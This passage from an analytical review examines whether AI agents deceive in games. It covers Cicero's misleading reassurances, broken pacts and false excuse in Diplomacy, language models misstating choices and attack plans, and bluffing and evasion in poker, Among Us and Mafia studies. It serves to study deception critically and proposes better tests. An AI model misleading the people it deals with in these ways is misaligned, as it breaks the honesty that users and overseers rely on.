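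Another of Cicero's filters estimates how each possible message would change the other players' moves and rejects messages that would make Cicero's own plan less successful. For example, telling England about a planned attack would be honest but would help England defend itself, so Cicero can say something harmless instead and leave England's false expectation in place.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022 against 82 people who had not been told that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

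### Did Cicero lie?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In an online question-and-answer session, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind about a move but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Mike Lewis, who worked on both Cicero and the earlier bargaining programs, as saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab".

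Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, rejected these claims after reading transcripts of Cicero's games. They describe three kinds of dishonesty:

- Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany it was ready to attack. The researchers call this premeditated deception.
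- Cicero made agreements and later broke them. As Austria, for example, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to, and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where Cicero had been. It replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's designers say that it breaks agreements because its plans change after it makes them. This explains many of the broken agreements, but not the remark about a girlfriend, which was false when Cicero made it. The remark probably came from imitating how people explain an absence. It was unrelated to any planned move, so tying messages to plans could not prevent it.

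The North Sea case is the most important. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero had already planned the attack with Germany when it reassured England. The order of the messages is good evidence that the reassurance was misleading, but weaker evidence that it was part of a plan to deceive, because the transcript does not show what Cicero intended when it wrote each message.

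Another possible explanation is Cicero's design. Only its moves for the current turn came from planning. Its intended moves for later turns came from a network that predicts what people would do, so Cicero could make a sincere-sounding promise about a later turn without having planned to keep it. Bakhtin and colleagues also say that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the course of a game. It would seem to need such a model to build a false alliance in order to betray it later.

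Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, which they say doesn't require the program to have beliefs or aims. By that definition, they have a reasonable case that Cicero deceives. But "premeditated" is a claim about what Cicero planned, which their definition can't support. The stronger description has still spread, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats it.

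Cicero's false statements arise differently from a poker program's bluffs, which persist because they increase its winnings during training. Cicero's self-play involved no conversation, and its language model learned by imitation, so training never rewarded a false message for helping it win. Expected game results influenced its messages mainly through the choice of moves to propose and the filter that hid damaging information. Hiding that information is therefore a clearer case of functional deception than the story about the girlfriend.

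Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, compared Cicero directly with people in 24 games. In each game, two to four people, who knew that some players were programs, played alongside several copies of Cicero. The researchers used a language-processing program to find promised moves and counted a promise as broken if the move was missing from the player's final orders.

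| Sender | Recipient | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 1.5% |
| Person | Cicero | 1.2% |
| Cicero | Person | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 0.57% |

By this measure Cicero was more reliable than the human players. However, only 51% of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also couldn't detect general promises of alliance, such as the reassurance to England. The researchers counted changes of plan as deception because the listener may rely on the original promise. They had logs of Cicero's intents, which could show whether a promise matched its plan, but they compared promises only with final orders.

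Human players suspected Cicero of lying more often than it seems to have deserved. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying, because players correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that other people admitted telling them.

People also lied more to Cicero than to one another. They labelled 273 of their messages to it as lies, about 5%, compared with about 2% of their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. If so, people were honest with one another partly to protect future cooperation, a reason that doesn't exist in a single hand of poker.

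Cicero's skill with words had little to do with its victories. It won 20 of the 24 games, but it persuaded people to change their moves in only 11% of its attempts, compared with 21% when people tried to persuade one another. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) quotes the view that Cicero repeats what players have said before and that its words don't reflect its actions. That view is too strong for Cicero's messages about the current turn, but it fits its promises about later turns.

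Players can also protect themselves without working out what a speaker intends. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses counterfactual reinforcement learning to look for Diplomacy offers that seem too good to be true. It warns that research on detecting deception may also help future systems hide it.

### Language models that choose before they speak

Making the agent act before it speaks rules out changes of plan. Taylor and Bergen (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, preregistering their hypotheses and methods before they collected data. Eight language models played games in which two players each choose A or B. The model chose in secret, then sent the other player a free-form message before that player chose. The instructions told the model to earn as many points as possible and did not mention lying.

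The main game was matching pennies, which is zero-sum. The researchers counted a trial as deceptive if the message indicated one choice and the model had made the other. In one comparison, every outcome was worth nothing. In a second, the other player had already chosen, so the message couldn't affect the result. Another version added a reminder that lying is morally wrong. Each model played each version 144 times.

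| Model | Matching pennies | Nothing at stake | Message comes too late | Reminder about lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 22% | 17% | 40% |

The other three models deceived in at most 5% of matching-pennies trials. All eight models are now old, but the experiment still provides the cleanest evidence here of statements that were false when made. Llama 3 70B misstated its choice in 22% of trials even when it had nothing to gain, so perhaps half of its false messages in matching pennies could be simple mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo sent almost all of its false messages when they could help it.

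How often these models made false statements depended on whether a message could influence the other player, which requires at least some information about how messages affect choices. But a model could do this without representing what the other player believes, by following the rule that misstating a choice helps when the listener has yet to choose.

Other results suggest that the models relied partly on associations from their training text. When Taylor and Bergen renamed the choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma from A and B to "cooperate" and "defect" without changing the payoffs, Claude 3 Opus's rate of deception rose from 30% to 71%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 27% to 63%. A player who only calculated payoffs would have no obvious reason to respond so strongly to the names.

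In a three-round version of matching pennies, all seven models that deceived at all did so less in the last round than in the first, and the drop was significant in six. Llama 3 70B's deception rate fell from 50% to 21%. The models also didn't behave like players protecting a reputation, who would have most reason to lie in the last round, when no one can retaliate.

More deception isn't always a better strategy, either. A player who always misstated her choice would reveal it to any opponent who noticed the pattern, like the buyer that always picks the item it doesn't prefer.

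### Announced attacks in a sustainability game

Evidence from longer interactions between language models is less clear. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of GPT-5 mini play a game of up to 40 turns. Each agent built industry and armies, could attack its neighbours, and drew on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, all the agents lost. The instructions falsely told the agents that they could restore it.

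On each turn, agents could announce whom they would attack on the next turn, if anyone. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. Without permission to lie, 44% of the announcements were false, and with explicit permission, 65% were. Bhandary and colleagues sorted the false announcements into three types:

| Type | Announcement | Next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Attack on one agent | No attack |
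| Diversion | Attack on one agent | Attack on a different agent |
| Backstab | No attack | Attack |

Most false announcements were bluffs or diversions. When agents were allowed to lie, diversions doubled from 17% to 34% of all announcements, while backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%. When agents had a record of their neighbours' past truthfulness, they made false announcements about as often but backstabbed less.

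The 44% figure may include changes of plan and inconsistent choices as well as lies. An agent announced its target a turn before it attacked, and its neighbours could gain or lose armies in between. If it sincerely planned to attack one neighbour but then switched to a weaker one, the switch counted as a diversion. Inconsistent choices could also count as diversions. An agent that picked one of five neighbours at random to announce, and again at random to attack, would name the wrong one 80% of the time without intending to mislead.

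The rise from 44% to 65% is better evidence of deliberate lying. Permission to lie gives an agent no obvious reason to change its plans more often, so at least some of the extra false announcements were probably false when the agents made them. However, permission also led to more attacks and more survivors, which could have changed how often agents revised their plans.

The low rate of backstabs also understates how often agents broke promises of peace, because it is a share of all announcements. If 2% of announcements were backstabs and agents promised peace in 40% of them, they broke one such promise in 20. If they promised peace in only 4%, they broke half. The researchers could separate lies from changes of plan by having each agent privately record its planned move before making an announcement, then comparing the announcement with the recorded plan and the eventual move.

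## Do language models bluff because they model their opponents?

The language models that Taylor and Bergen tested misstated their choices mostly when doing so could benefit them, but a simple rule about messages could produce the same pattern. Models that keep notes as they play seem to offer a way to tell whether a model is following such a rule or modeling its opponent, because a researcher can read what it has written about the opponent and check whether it bluffs accordingly. Lin and Hou (2026) tried this with poker in *Readable Minds*.

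### Poker with and without notes

Lin and Hou had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, play no-limit Texas hold'em against one another for 100 hands. In some sessions the agents could keep a file of notes between hands, and in some their instructions included advice on odds, position and which hands to play. Lin and Hou ran each of the four combinations five times, for 20 sessions in all.

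The study counted two kinds of bluff. A plain bluff is a raise with a weak hand, regardless of the opponent. A model-based bluff is one the agent makes because its model of the opponent predicts a fold.

| Notes | Poker advice | Hands with a plain bluff | Hands with a model-based bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 19.8% | 0% |

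Before one model-based bluff, an agent noted that a player called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", the third of four betting rounds. It later raised with a nine and a six in three consecutive rounds until its opponent folded.

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind. The table supports the more modest conclusion that these models bluff without any written model of the opponent, since agents with no notes made plain bluffs in about one hand in six.

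### Did the notes cause the bluffs?

The zeros in the table are less informative than they look. Lin and Hou measured opponent modelling by grading the notes files, and they barred the agents without notes from creating any files. The graders therefore had almost nowhere to find an opponent model in those sessions, even if an agent's decisions depended on one. Lin and Hou reply that these agents saw the same game information and still developed no models. But a player can act on a prediction without writing it down, as DeepNash must whenever it acts on one.

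The instructions also differed in that agents with notes were invited to write, which may itself have prompted them to reflect on their opponents. Lin and Hou describe the opponent modelling as unprompted, but they also told the agents without poker advice to track their opponents.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded all 2,950 snapshots of notes on a scale from 0 (nothing about opponents) to 5 (what an opponent thinks of the agent). GPT-4o regraded 127 of them, chose the same level for 79.5%, and never differed by more than one level. This agreement is good evidence about what the notes contain, but it can't show that the notes influenced the betting.

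There is some evidence that the notes led agents to make bluffs they would not otherwise have made. If the notes had only supplied reasons for bluffs the agents would have made anyway, plain bluffs should have become rarer as the graders counted more bluffs as model-based. Among agents with poker advice, plain bluffs instead rose from 14% of hands to 25%. However, the notes may simply have made the agents more aggressive. Agents with notes but no advice scored 4.03 on a standard measure of aggression, twice the score of agents with neither.

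Lin and Hou looked for more specific effects, with unclear results. Agents with notes varied their raising more between opponents than agents without notes did, but the 95% interval for this difference included zero. After an agent wrote its first note on an opponent, its play against that opponent changed about twice as much as the play of agents without notes changed at arbitrary points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Agents often wrote their first description of an opponent within seven hands. Betting rates calculated from so few hands vary widely, so some of the apparent change may be noise.

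The notes were also barely accurate. Lin and Hou checked 56 descriptions of opponents' habits against what those opponents did, and 31 (55.4%) had the direction right. Random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. More emphatic descriptions did tend to be about players who differed more from the rest of the table, so the agents seem to have been better at noticing that someone was unusual than at identifying how. All the players were copies of one model, which left few lasting differences to notice.

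A mistaken note can still cause a bluff, but it is unlikely to make the bluff more profitable. Lin and Hou argue that agents with notes departed from standard play to exploit their opponents. Among agents with poker advice, those with notes followed a chart of recommended opening hands 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without. But the chart is for a full table, and Lin and Hou acknowledge that good players enter many more pots at a three-player table. Departing from the chart could be exploitation, better play in general, or a mistake. The winnings don't show which, because at each table either all three players had notes or none did.

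Even if the notes did cause the bluffs, most of the model-based ones need only a prediction of behaviour. "Doyle folds to aggression" describes what Doyle does, not what he believes. In a few notes, the model also attributes a belief to the opponent and predicts his response from it, as in "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through". This is a second-order belief, at least as written. It is also standard poker wisdom, and Lin and Hou accept that the model had probably read about poker strategy in training.

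### A control that would settle it

Lin and Hou suggest another condition in which agents write reflections about their opponents but can't keep them. This would separate the effect of memory from the effect of being asked to reflect. It would not show whether the agents act on what they write.

Swapping the notes would be a better test. Suppose an agent plays two scripted opponents, one that folds to 70% of bets and one that folds to 30%. The researchers let it keep the full record of play but swap its notes on the two players. If it then bluffs more against the player listed in its notes as folding more often, it is using the notes to choose whom to bluff. If it still bluffs more against the player who actually folds more often, it is relying on the record of play instead. If it bluffs both equally, it isn't targeting its bluffs. The researchers could count bluffs from the cards and bets,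 without asking a language model to judge motives.

The same method could test for second-order beliefs. The researchers would keep the opponent's folding record the same and change only the line about what he thinks of the agent, from "he thinks I never bluff" to "he thinks I bluff constantly". An agent that uses the opponent's belief should then bluff less.

### Vague answers in Among Us

Language models can also bluff with words. In hidden-role games such as Among Us, Mafia and Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them and vote them out. A guilty player bluffs by talking as an innocent one would.

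In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2, a 2024 model. Each game had four to eight players. The crewmates had tasks to finish, while one or more impostors tried to kill them unseen. When someone found a body or called a meeting, the survivors talked for three rounds and then voted on whom to eject.

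The researchers used Google's Gemini to sort deceptive statements into types. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with two human judges 86% of the time, more often than the judges agreed with each other.

| Type of statement | Share of deceptive statements |
|---|---|
| Equivocation (vague or noncommittal) | 91.2% |
| Falsification (stating something false) | 2.2% |
| Concealment (leaving out something relevant) | 0.7% |
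| Unclassified or missing | 6.0% |

None of these types predicted which side would win. Vague statements were more common in games with more ejections, and Milkowski and Weninger suggest that impostors become more evasive under suspicion. But every ejection requires a meeting, and every meeting adds three rounds of talk, so games with more ejections would contain more vague statements even if nobody became more evasive.

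An impostor who claims to have been nearby but seen nothing sounds much like a crewmate who did see nothing. The claim fits the definition of a bluff, but making it doesn't require a model of the listener. Milkowski and Weninger offer a simpler explanation: safety training discourages lies but doesn't penalize vagueness. The classifier also assigned these categories to statements by crewmates, who have no guilt to hide, so some of the equivocation may just be the model's usual style.

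### Asking players what they believe

In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) questioned agents directly during seven-player games of Mafia. After every public statement, their program copied each agent's conversation, asked the copy about the other players, and kept the answers out of the game. The questioning doesn't seem to have disturbed play, since the Mafia side won 84 of 120 games with it and 89 of 120 without it.

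In 30 games between copies of a DeepSeek model, the players became better informed as they talked. Innocent players identified 1.5% of the Mafia members they were asked about in the first round and 62.5% in the second. They were also overconfident. When they stated at least 80% confidence in a player's role, they averaged 89.6% confidence but were right 61.4% of the time.

The players' beliefs about their own reputations matter more for bluffing. In 5,301 comparisons, agents predicted 1,105 times that another player suspected them, but the other player's answer showed suspicion only 420 times. These predictions are explicit second-order beliefs about particular players, and they tend to overestimate suspicion.

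The size of this error depends on how the researchers define suspicion. They counted one player as suspecting another only if the first labelled the second as Mafia with at least 50% confidence. In one game, Bailey ranked Gray as the most suspicious player but still labelled Gray a villager, and later voted against Gray. This definition would not count Bailey as suspecting Gray, so an agent in Gray's position that predicted Bailey's suspicion would be marked wrong.

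Players' stated suspicions usually matched their votes. A player's top suspect just before a vote was the person he voted against in 176 of 204 cases (86.3%), compared with 23.5% for random choice. Karpov and colleagues report no similar comparison for second-order beliefs, such as whether Mafia players who think they are under suspicion change their story. The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same question five times at each of nine saved points, 47% of the pairs of answers disagreed, mostly during introductions and night actions.

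### Confident and wrong when acting

A model's stated belief can also have little to do with its move. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested this with a version of chess in which each player can secretly make a different piece royal, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins. On each turn, a language model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

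The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, captured 62 pieces that it had given more than a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of them was. Four other model set-ups did better, ranging from two correct out of 14 to four out of eight, but they made very few such captures.

A better player might not have identified the royal piece more reliably than the models did. Their scripted opponent moved its royal status at nearly random times, and even a program with full access to the game's internal state could not reliably beat guessing with equal odds among the remaining pieces. Joshi also notes that pieces open to capture are less likely than others to be royal. The models' mistake was to claim confidence when the game gave them almost no information. A separate benchmark rated Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of 15 models, so the extreme result may be due more to that model than to hidden information.

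Joshi's other finding bears more directly on the notes in *Readable Minds*. In 74% of the captures Flash-Lite made after naming at least two possible squares for the royal piece, it took a piece on a square it had not named. In one game it gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece happened to be the royal one, so Flash-Lite won.

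Stated beliefs matched actions much better in Mafia than in chess, probably because choosing whom to vote for in Mafia is nearly the same as deciding whom you suspect most, while there are many reasons to capture a chess piece. A poker bluff is more like the chess move, because an agent may raise for reasons such as its position, the size of the pot or a general habit of aggression. An agent could therefore believe its own note that an opponent folds too often, and that belief could still have little effect on whether it raises. Sobotka and colleagues similarly found that the beliefs probes could read inside language models had only a weak effect on play.

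### Are models better at deceiving than at detecting?

Several studies suggest that language models are better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Joshi cites *WOLF*, a study of Werewolf in which the werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, while the other players judged statements correctly only about 52% of the time. Milkowski and Weninger cite earlier work on Among Us in which models trained to reason were often better at producing deception than at spotting it.

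The *WOLF* figures don't support a comparison by themselves, because the 31% is how often werewolves tried to deceive and the 52% is how often listeners judged correctly. *WOLF* also treated speakers' own reports of whether they were being honest as the correct answers.

Win rates are also hard to interpret. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams and four games, including Secret Mafia. Players generally won more often as Mafia than in other roles. One team raised its villagers' win rate from 16% to 60%, while its Mafia players won between 88% and 96% of their games. The rules alone could produce most of the Mafia's advantage, even though it looks like the result of strong deception and weak detection.

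Secret Mafia has six players, two of them Mafia. The Mafia kill someone each night and win once they make up half of the survivors. Suppose the doctor never saves anyone and each day's vote removes a player at random. Five players remain after the first night, and the villagers must remove a Mafia member that day, which has a two in five chance. Three players remain after the second night, and the villagers must then remove the last Mafia member, which has a one in three chance. The villagers therefore win 2/15 of games, or 13%, and the Mafia win 87%. The team's villagers began at about this level, so its Mafia players had little room to improve their win rate by lying well. Several teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as Mafia.

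The competition's rankings are an even worse measure of deception. Half of the Secret Mafia games in the final stage contained an invalid move. The top-ranked small model played 130 games. Another player made an invalid move in 129 of them, and an opponent's invalid move ended the game in 61. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, so an agent could rank highly by making legal moves while others made invalid ones.

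One of the teams also found that keeping track of other players can make a model play worse. Adding a layer for memory and deduction to a model that had no training in using it lowered the win rate from 25% to 16.7%. After training on a stronger model's reasoning, the same design won 45% of its games.

Training can also improve detection directly. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to find the two evil players in a simplified version of the hidden-role game Avalon. Language models wrote all the dialogue, using assigned tactics such as false accusations and half-truths. The small model learned to write out how suspicious each player was, what each believed, and, for strong suspects, what they wanted others to believe. The best version also learned to name the tactics.

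| Detector | Games with both evil players identified, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Random guess | about 4 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |

With 25 games, the differences among the leading models could easily be due to chance. The trained detector also had an advantage, because its training games came from the same generator as the test games. In 20 games between people, it identified the evil pair in 35%. The untrained model identified the pair in 20% with the same prompt and 40% with the other prompt. Training improved the detectors' round-by-round judgments of human players but did not reliably improve their final verdicts. Saad and colleagues did not train a version without the written beliefs, so we can't tell from the results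 whether it helped to reason about what a deceiver wants others to believe.

The evidence for a general gap between deceiving and detecting deception is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures. To measure such a gap, researchers would need to have the same model lie to a fixed set of listeners and judge a fixed set of liars, then compare both scores with chance.

### Public tournaments

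Public tournaments rank models by results, and the rankings soon go out of date. In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind and Kaggle were adding Werewolf and poker to their public contest between models. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf table. Kelly says that these two models could spot players whose votes contradicted their public claims. The ranking combines play as villager and as werewolf, so it doesn't show which role a model plays better.

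Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands of Texas hold'em at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 came first, only slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Reading opponents could improve a model's results in this format, unlike in matches against a program that plays close to equilibrium, but the ratings don't measure that skill separately from generally sound play.

Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* lists results up to May 2026 for matches against GTO Wizard AI, the near-equilibrium program described earlier. The losses below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

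| Player | Loss without written rules | Loss with written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 | 57 |
| Simple program with no language model | – | 132 |

The written rules from *PokerSkill* alone cut GPT-5.5's losses by more than half, which shows how much a model can improve at poker without learning anything about its opponent. These scores describe the first half of 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since the tournaments.

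## When does exploiting a belief require representing it?

A bluff succeeds when an opponent draws the wrong conclusion, so it seems the bluffer must have that conclusion in mind. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner argued this in a 1983 study of children, and Keller and Eisenmann (2026) repeat the argument in *Understanding Large Language Models* when they discuss whether language models can deceive. On this view, a deceiver's plan must include the victim's false belief as a sub-goal. In the pot-of-1 game, the bettor wants his opponent to fold, and she will fold if she thinks his hand is strong, so he bets to make her think so. If he had no idea that she could be wrong about his hand, he would have no reason to expect the bet to work.

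People can work out lies they have never met before, which supports the argument. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* summarises Wimmer and Perner's test of this ability. In their stories, as in the Sally-Anne test, someone moves a character's object while he is away. The character then wants to mislead a rival about where it is, but because he is mistaken himself, he will send the rival to its real location. A child who assumed that liars always point away from the object would get this wrong. Yet children who knew where the character would look for the object also worked out where he would send a rival and a friend 85% of the time.

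Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, give the opposing argument. They accept that chimpanzees form general ideas about behaviour, such as "threat display", and predict what usually follows. A chimpanzee might reason that a rival who is looking away can't see the food, and so won't chase anyone who takes it. But to reason this way, it must already connect looking away with not chasing, and it could act on that connection alone. The step about seeing adds no new prediction. Similarly, a bettor could go straight from "players in this position usually fold" to betting.

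Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, imagines three animals that each steal food from a companion. One grooms its companion and grabs the food when the companion lies back, another waits until its companion is sexually excited, and the third throws something for its companion to chase. Each may have learned only that this is a good moment to grab food, though an observer might credit all three with a plan to deceive.

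Wimmer and Perner's argument holds for an agent that plans by reasoning backwards from what it wants, and for intentional deception it is true almost by definition. But a trained policy may not contain a plan. The robots that misled one another by lighting up away from food had controllers made of 30 numbers. Behaviour alone often can't show whether an agent is planning. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is, and GPT-4 consistently suggests pointing to another room. A planner would do this, but so would a model that had learned from stories that people misdirect burglars.

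### A table of histories

A little algebra shows how far the rule-based argument reaches. Let *h* be the history, meaning everything the bettor has seen so far, and let *r* be the opponent's response to his action *a*. The value of the action is

*V*(*h*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *h*, *a*) × *u*(*h*, *a*, *r*)

Here *P* is the probability of each response, and *u* is what he then earns on average, including in later deals. Her belief doesn't appear. If her response depends on a belief *b*, he can calculate its probability as

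*P*(*r* | *h*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*b* | *h*, *a*) × *P*(*r* | *b*, *h*, *a*)

but the sum removes *b* again. Someone who already knows how often she folds after each history gains nothing by also knowing why.

Now suppose the bettor faces a fixed set of opponents, each with a fixed probability of appearing. Every history then has at least one best action, and he could list one for each history in a table. The table can match any policy that tracks beliefs, because such a policy also assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history.

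Zhu and colleagues formalize this for games in which everyone sees the full state. If the other players' policies depend only on that state, an agent can treat them as part of the environment. It averages over their possible actions to get the probability of each next state and its own expected reward. This leaves a decision problem for one agent, and solving it requires only one action per state. Zhu and colleagues add that the same approach works when the other players' policies depend on a limited stretch of history.

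An opponent who is fixed in this sense can still change her behaviour. If she always learns from experience in the same way, her next response depends on the history, so the table can account for her learning.

The difficulty is the size of the table. If the bettor always bets his winning hands, a deal in the pot-of-1 game can go five ways from his point of view. He bets a winner and she folds or calls, he bluffs and she folds or calls, or he checks. After *n* deals there are 5ⁿ possible histories, and the table needs a separate entry for whether he should bluff next time after each one.

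| Deals so far | Possible histories | Possible totals of folds and calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 21 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 66 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 231 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 5,151 |

A bettor who remembers only how many times the caller has folded and called needs far fewer entries, but he can't tell whether she caught him bluffing just now or long ago. Her belief can be a better summary of the history. In the earlier example, the caller thinks the bettor is either honest or wild, and her response depends only on the probability she gives to each type, so all histories that leave her with the same probability can share an entry.

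Training can't fill a large table one entry at a time, either. A million practice matches of ten deals would reach at most about a tenth of the histories in the second row. For the rest, a program has to generalise from similar histories, and what it represents determines which histories it treats as similar. So a bluffer with a fixed set of opponents never strictly needs to represent their beliefs, but it may need to if it is to play well with limited memory and training.

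### Two players who fold equally often

To find out whether an agent represents beliefs, researchers need a situation where a belief and a habit lead to different behaviour. Suppose two opponents, Ada and Bea, both fold to 70% of bets. Ada folds because she thinks the bettor seldom bluffs, and calls now and then to check. Bea folds that often out of habit. A bluff against either earns 0.4 on average, as it did against the habitual folder discussed earlier.

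Each of them then calls a bluff and sees the losing hand. Ada changes her mind about the bettor and now folds to only 30% of his bets, while Bea folds as often as before.

| | Ada folds | Next bluff earns | Bea folds | Next bluff earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 0.4 | 70% | 0.4 |
| After | 30% | −0.4 | 70% | 0.4 |

A bettor who understands why Ada was folding will stop bluffing her at once, but one who relies on her overall record will be slow to notice that she now folds less often. If she had folded to 14 of his first 20 bets, it would take about 20 more bets for her folding rate to fall to one half. If he bets every hand in the meantime, about ten of those bets will be bluffs, and he will lose about 4 units on them in total.

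An agent that met many players like Ada in training could also stop bluffing at once, because its table would have an entry for this situation. The test separates the two kinds of agent only if training left out that kind of exposure. Called bluffs are hard to leave out, but researchers could use a different event, such as the dealer turning over the bettor's losing hand after Ada has folded. Ada would then know that he bluffs, but her record of folds and calls would stay the same.

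The agent also needs some evidence of why each player folds. If Ada and Bea had behaved identically, no one could tell them apart. But suppose Ada folded to half of his bets at first and more often after seeing him show several winners, while Bea folded 70% of the time from the start. The agent has then seen Ada respond to what she learns about him, though it has never seen how she responds to this kind of news.

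A simple rule such as "players fold less after the dealer shows a bluff" would be wrong about Bea. A better rule is that players who fold more after seeing strong hands will fold less after seeing weak ones. To use this rule, an agent needs a quantity for each player that rises with evidence of strength, falls with evidence of bluffing, and determines how often the agent expects her to fold. If that quantity also leads to correct predictions after other new kinds of evidence, it is hard to say what more representing her belief would involve. Researchers would need to test several kinds of evidence, because an agent could get one right by luck.

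Bea matters as much to the test as Ada, because the agent has to decide for itself whether each opponent's beliefs matter. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether and how deeply to model another mind, and then reasoning correctly about it. They argue that most tests of language models cover only the second step, since the question makes it obvious that someone's belief matters. When they asked GPT-4o how many levels of belief each question in two such tests required, its answers were nearly perfect. An agent that mistakes Bea's habit for a belief will stop bluffing her and lose money.

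### An opponent who has seen the card

A harder test changes what the players know. Suppose Ada sees the bettor's card in a mirror, and he notices that she has seen it. She will now call every bluff and fold to every winning hand, although nothing in her past play suggests this. In another version, she glimpses a different card and mistakes it for his, so she thinks he has a winning card when he has a losing one, and vice versa.

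| What Ada has seen | Her response to a bet | A bluff earns | A bet with a winner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Folds 70% of the time | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| His real card | Calls bluffs, folds to winners | −1 | 1 |
| A misleading card | Folds to bluffs, calls winners | 1 | 2 |

The third case tests whether the agent has merely learned to be careful around mirrors, because here it should bluff with every losing hand. Against Bea, the figures in the first row apply in all three cases, because her habit doesn't depend on what she sees.

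Many game-playing programs couldn't take this test. ReBeL has no input for what an opponent has seen in a mirror, and it calculates as if she knows only her own cards and the public record. Researchers can tell a language model about the mirror, but the model may fail to infer what the mirror reveals.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar problem in a test by the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In the standard story, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and wrongly expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 could handle this version but often failed when the bag was transparent. Later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the person could see. A model that keeps bluffing in front of the mirror might likewise misunderstand mirrors rather than beliefs, so researchers should check separately whether it knows Ada can see the card.

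### The same dispute about apes

Psychologists who study apes have spent decades trying to rule out explanations based on behavioural rules. Povinelli and Vonk discuss an experiment in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food hidden in one of two cups. The subordinate went for the food more often if the dominant had not watched someone hide it. The subordinate may have known that the dominant was ignorant, or it may have learned that dominants go after food they were facing when it was put there.

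When the experimenters replaced the dominant animal that had watched with one that had not, the subordinate again became bolder. A rule about which animal was present also explains this. Povinelli and Vonk argue that experimenters could add such controls forever, because a slightly longer rule can explain each new result.

Heyes proposed a solution. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one opaque and one see-through, that look the same from the outside except for the colour of their rims. Before the test, it never sees anyone else wear them. Two trainers then each put on one pair while a third person hides food, and each trainer points to a container. If the chimpanzee follows the trainer in the see-through goggles, it can't have learned to do so by watching how people in goggles behave. Povinelli and Vonk suggest a similar test with red and blue buckets. They set two conditions: the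 cue must be arbitrary, and the animal must never have seen how others behave when the cue is present.

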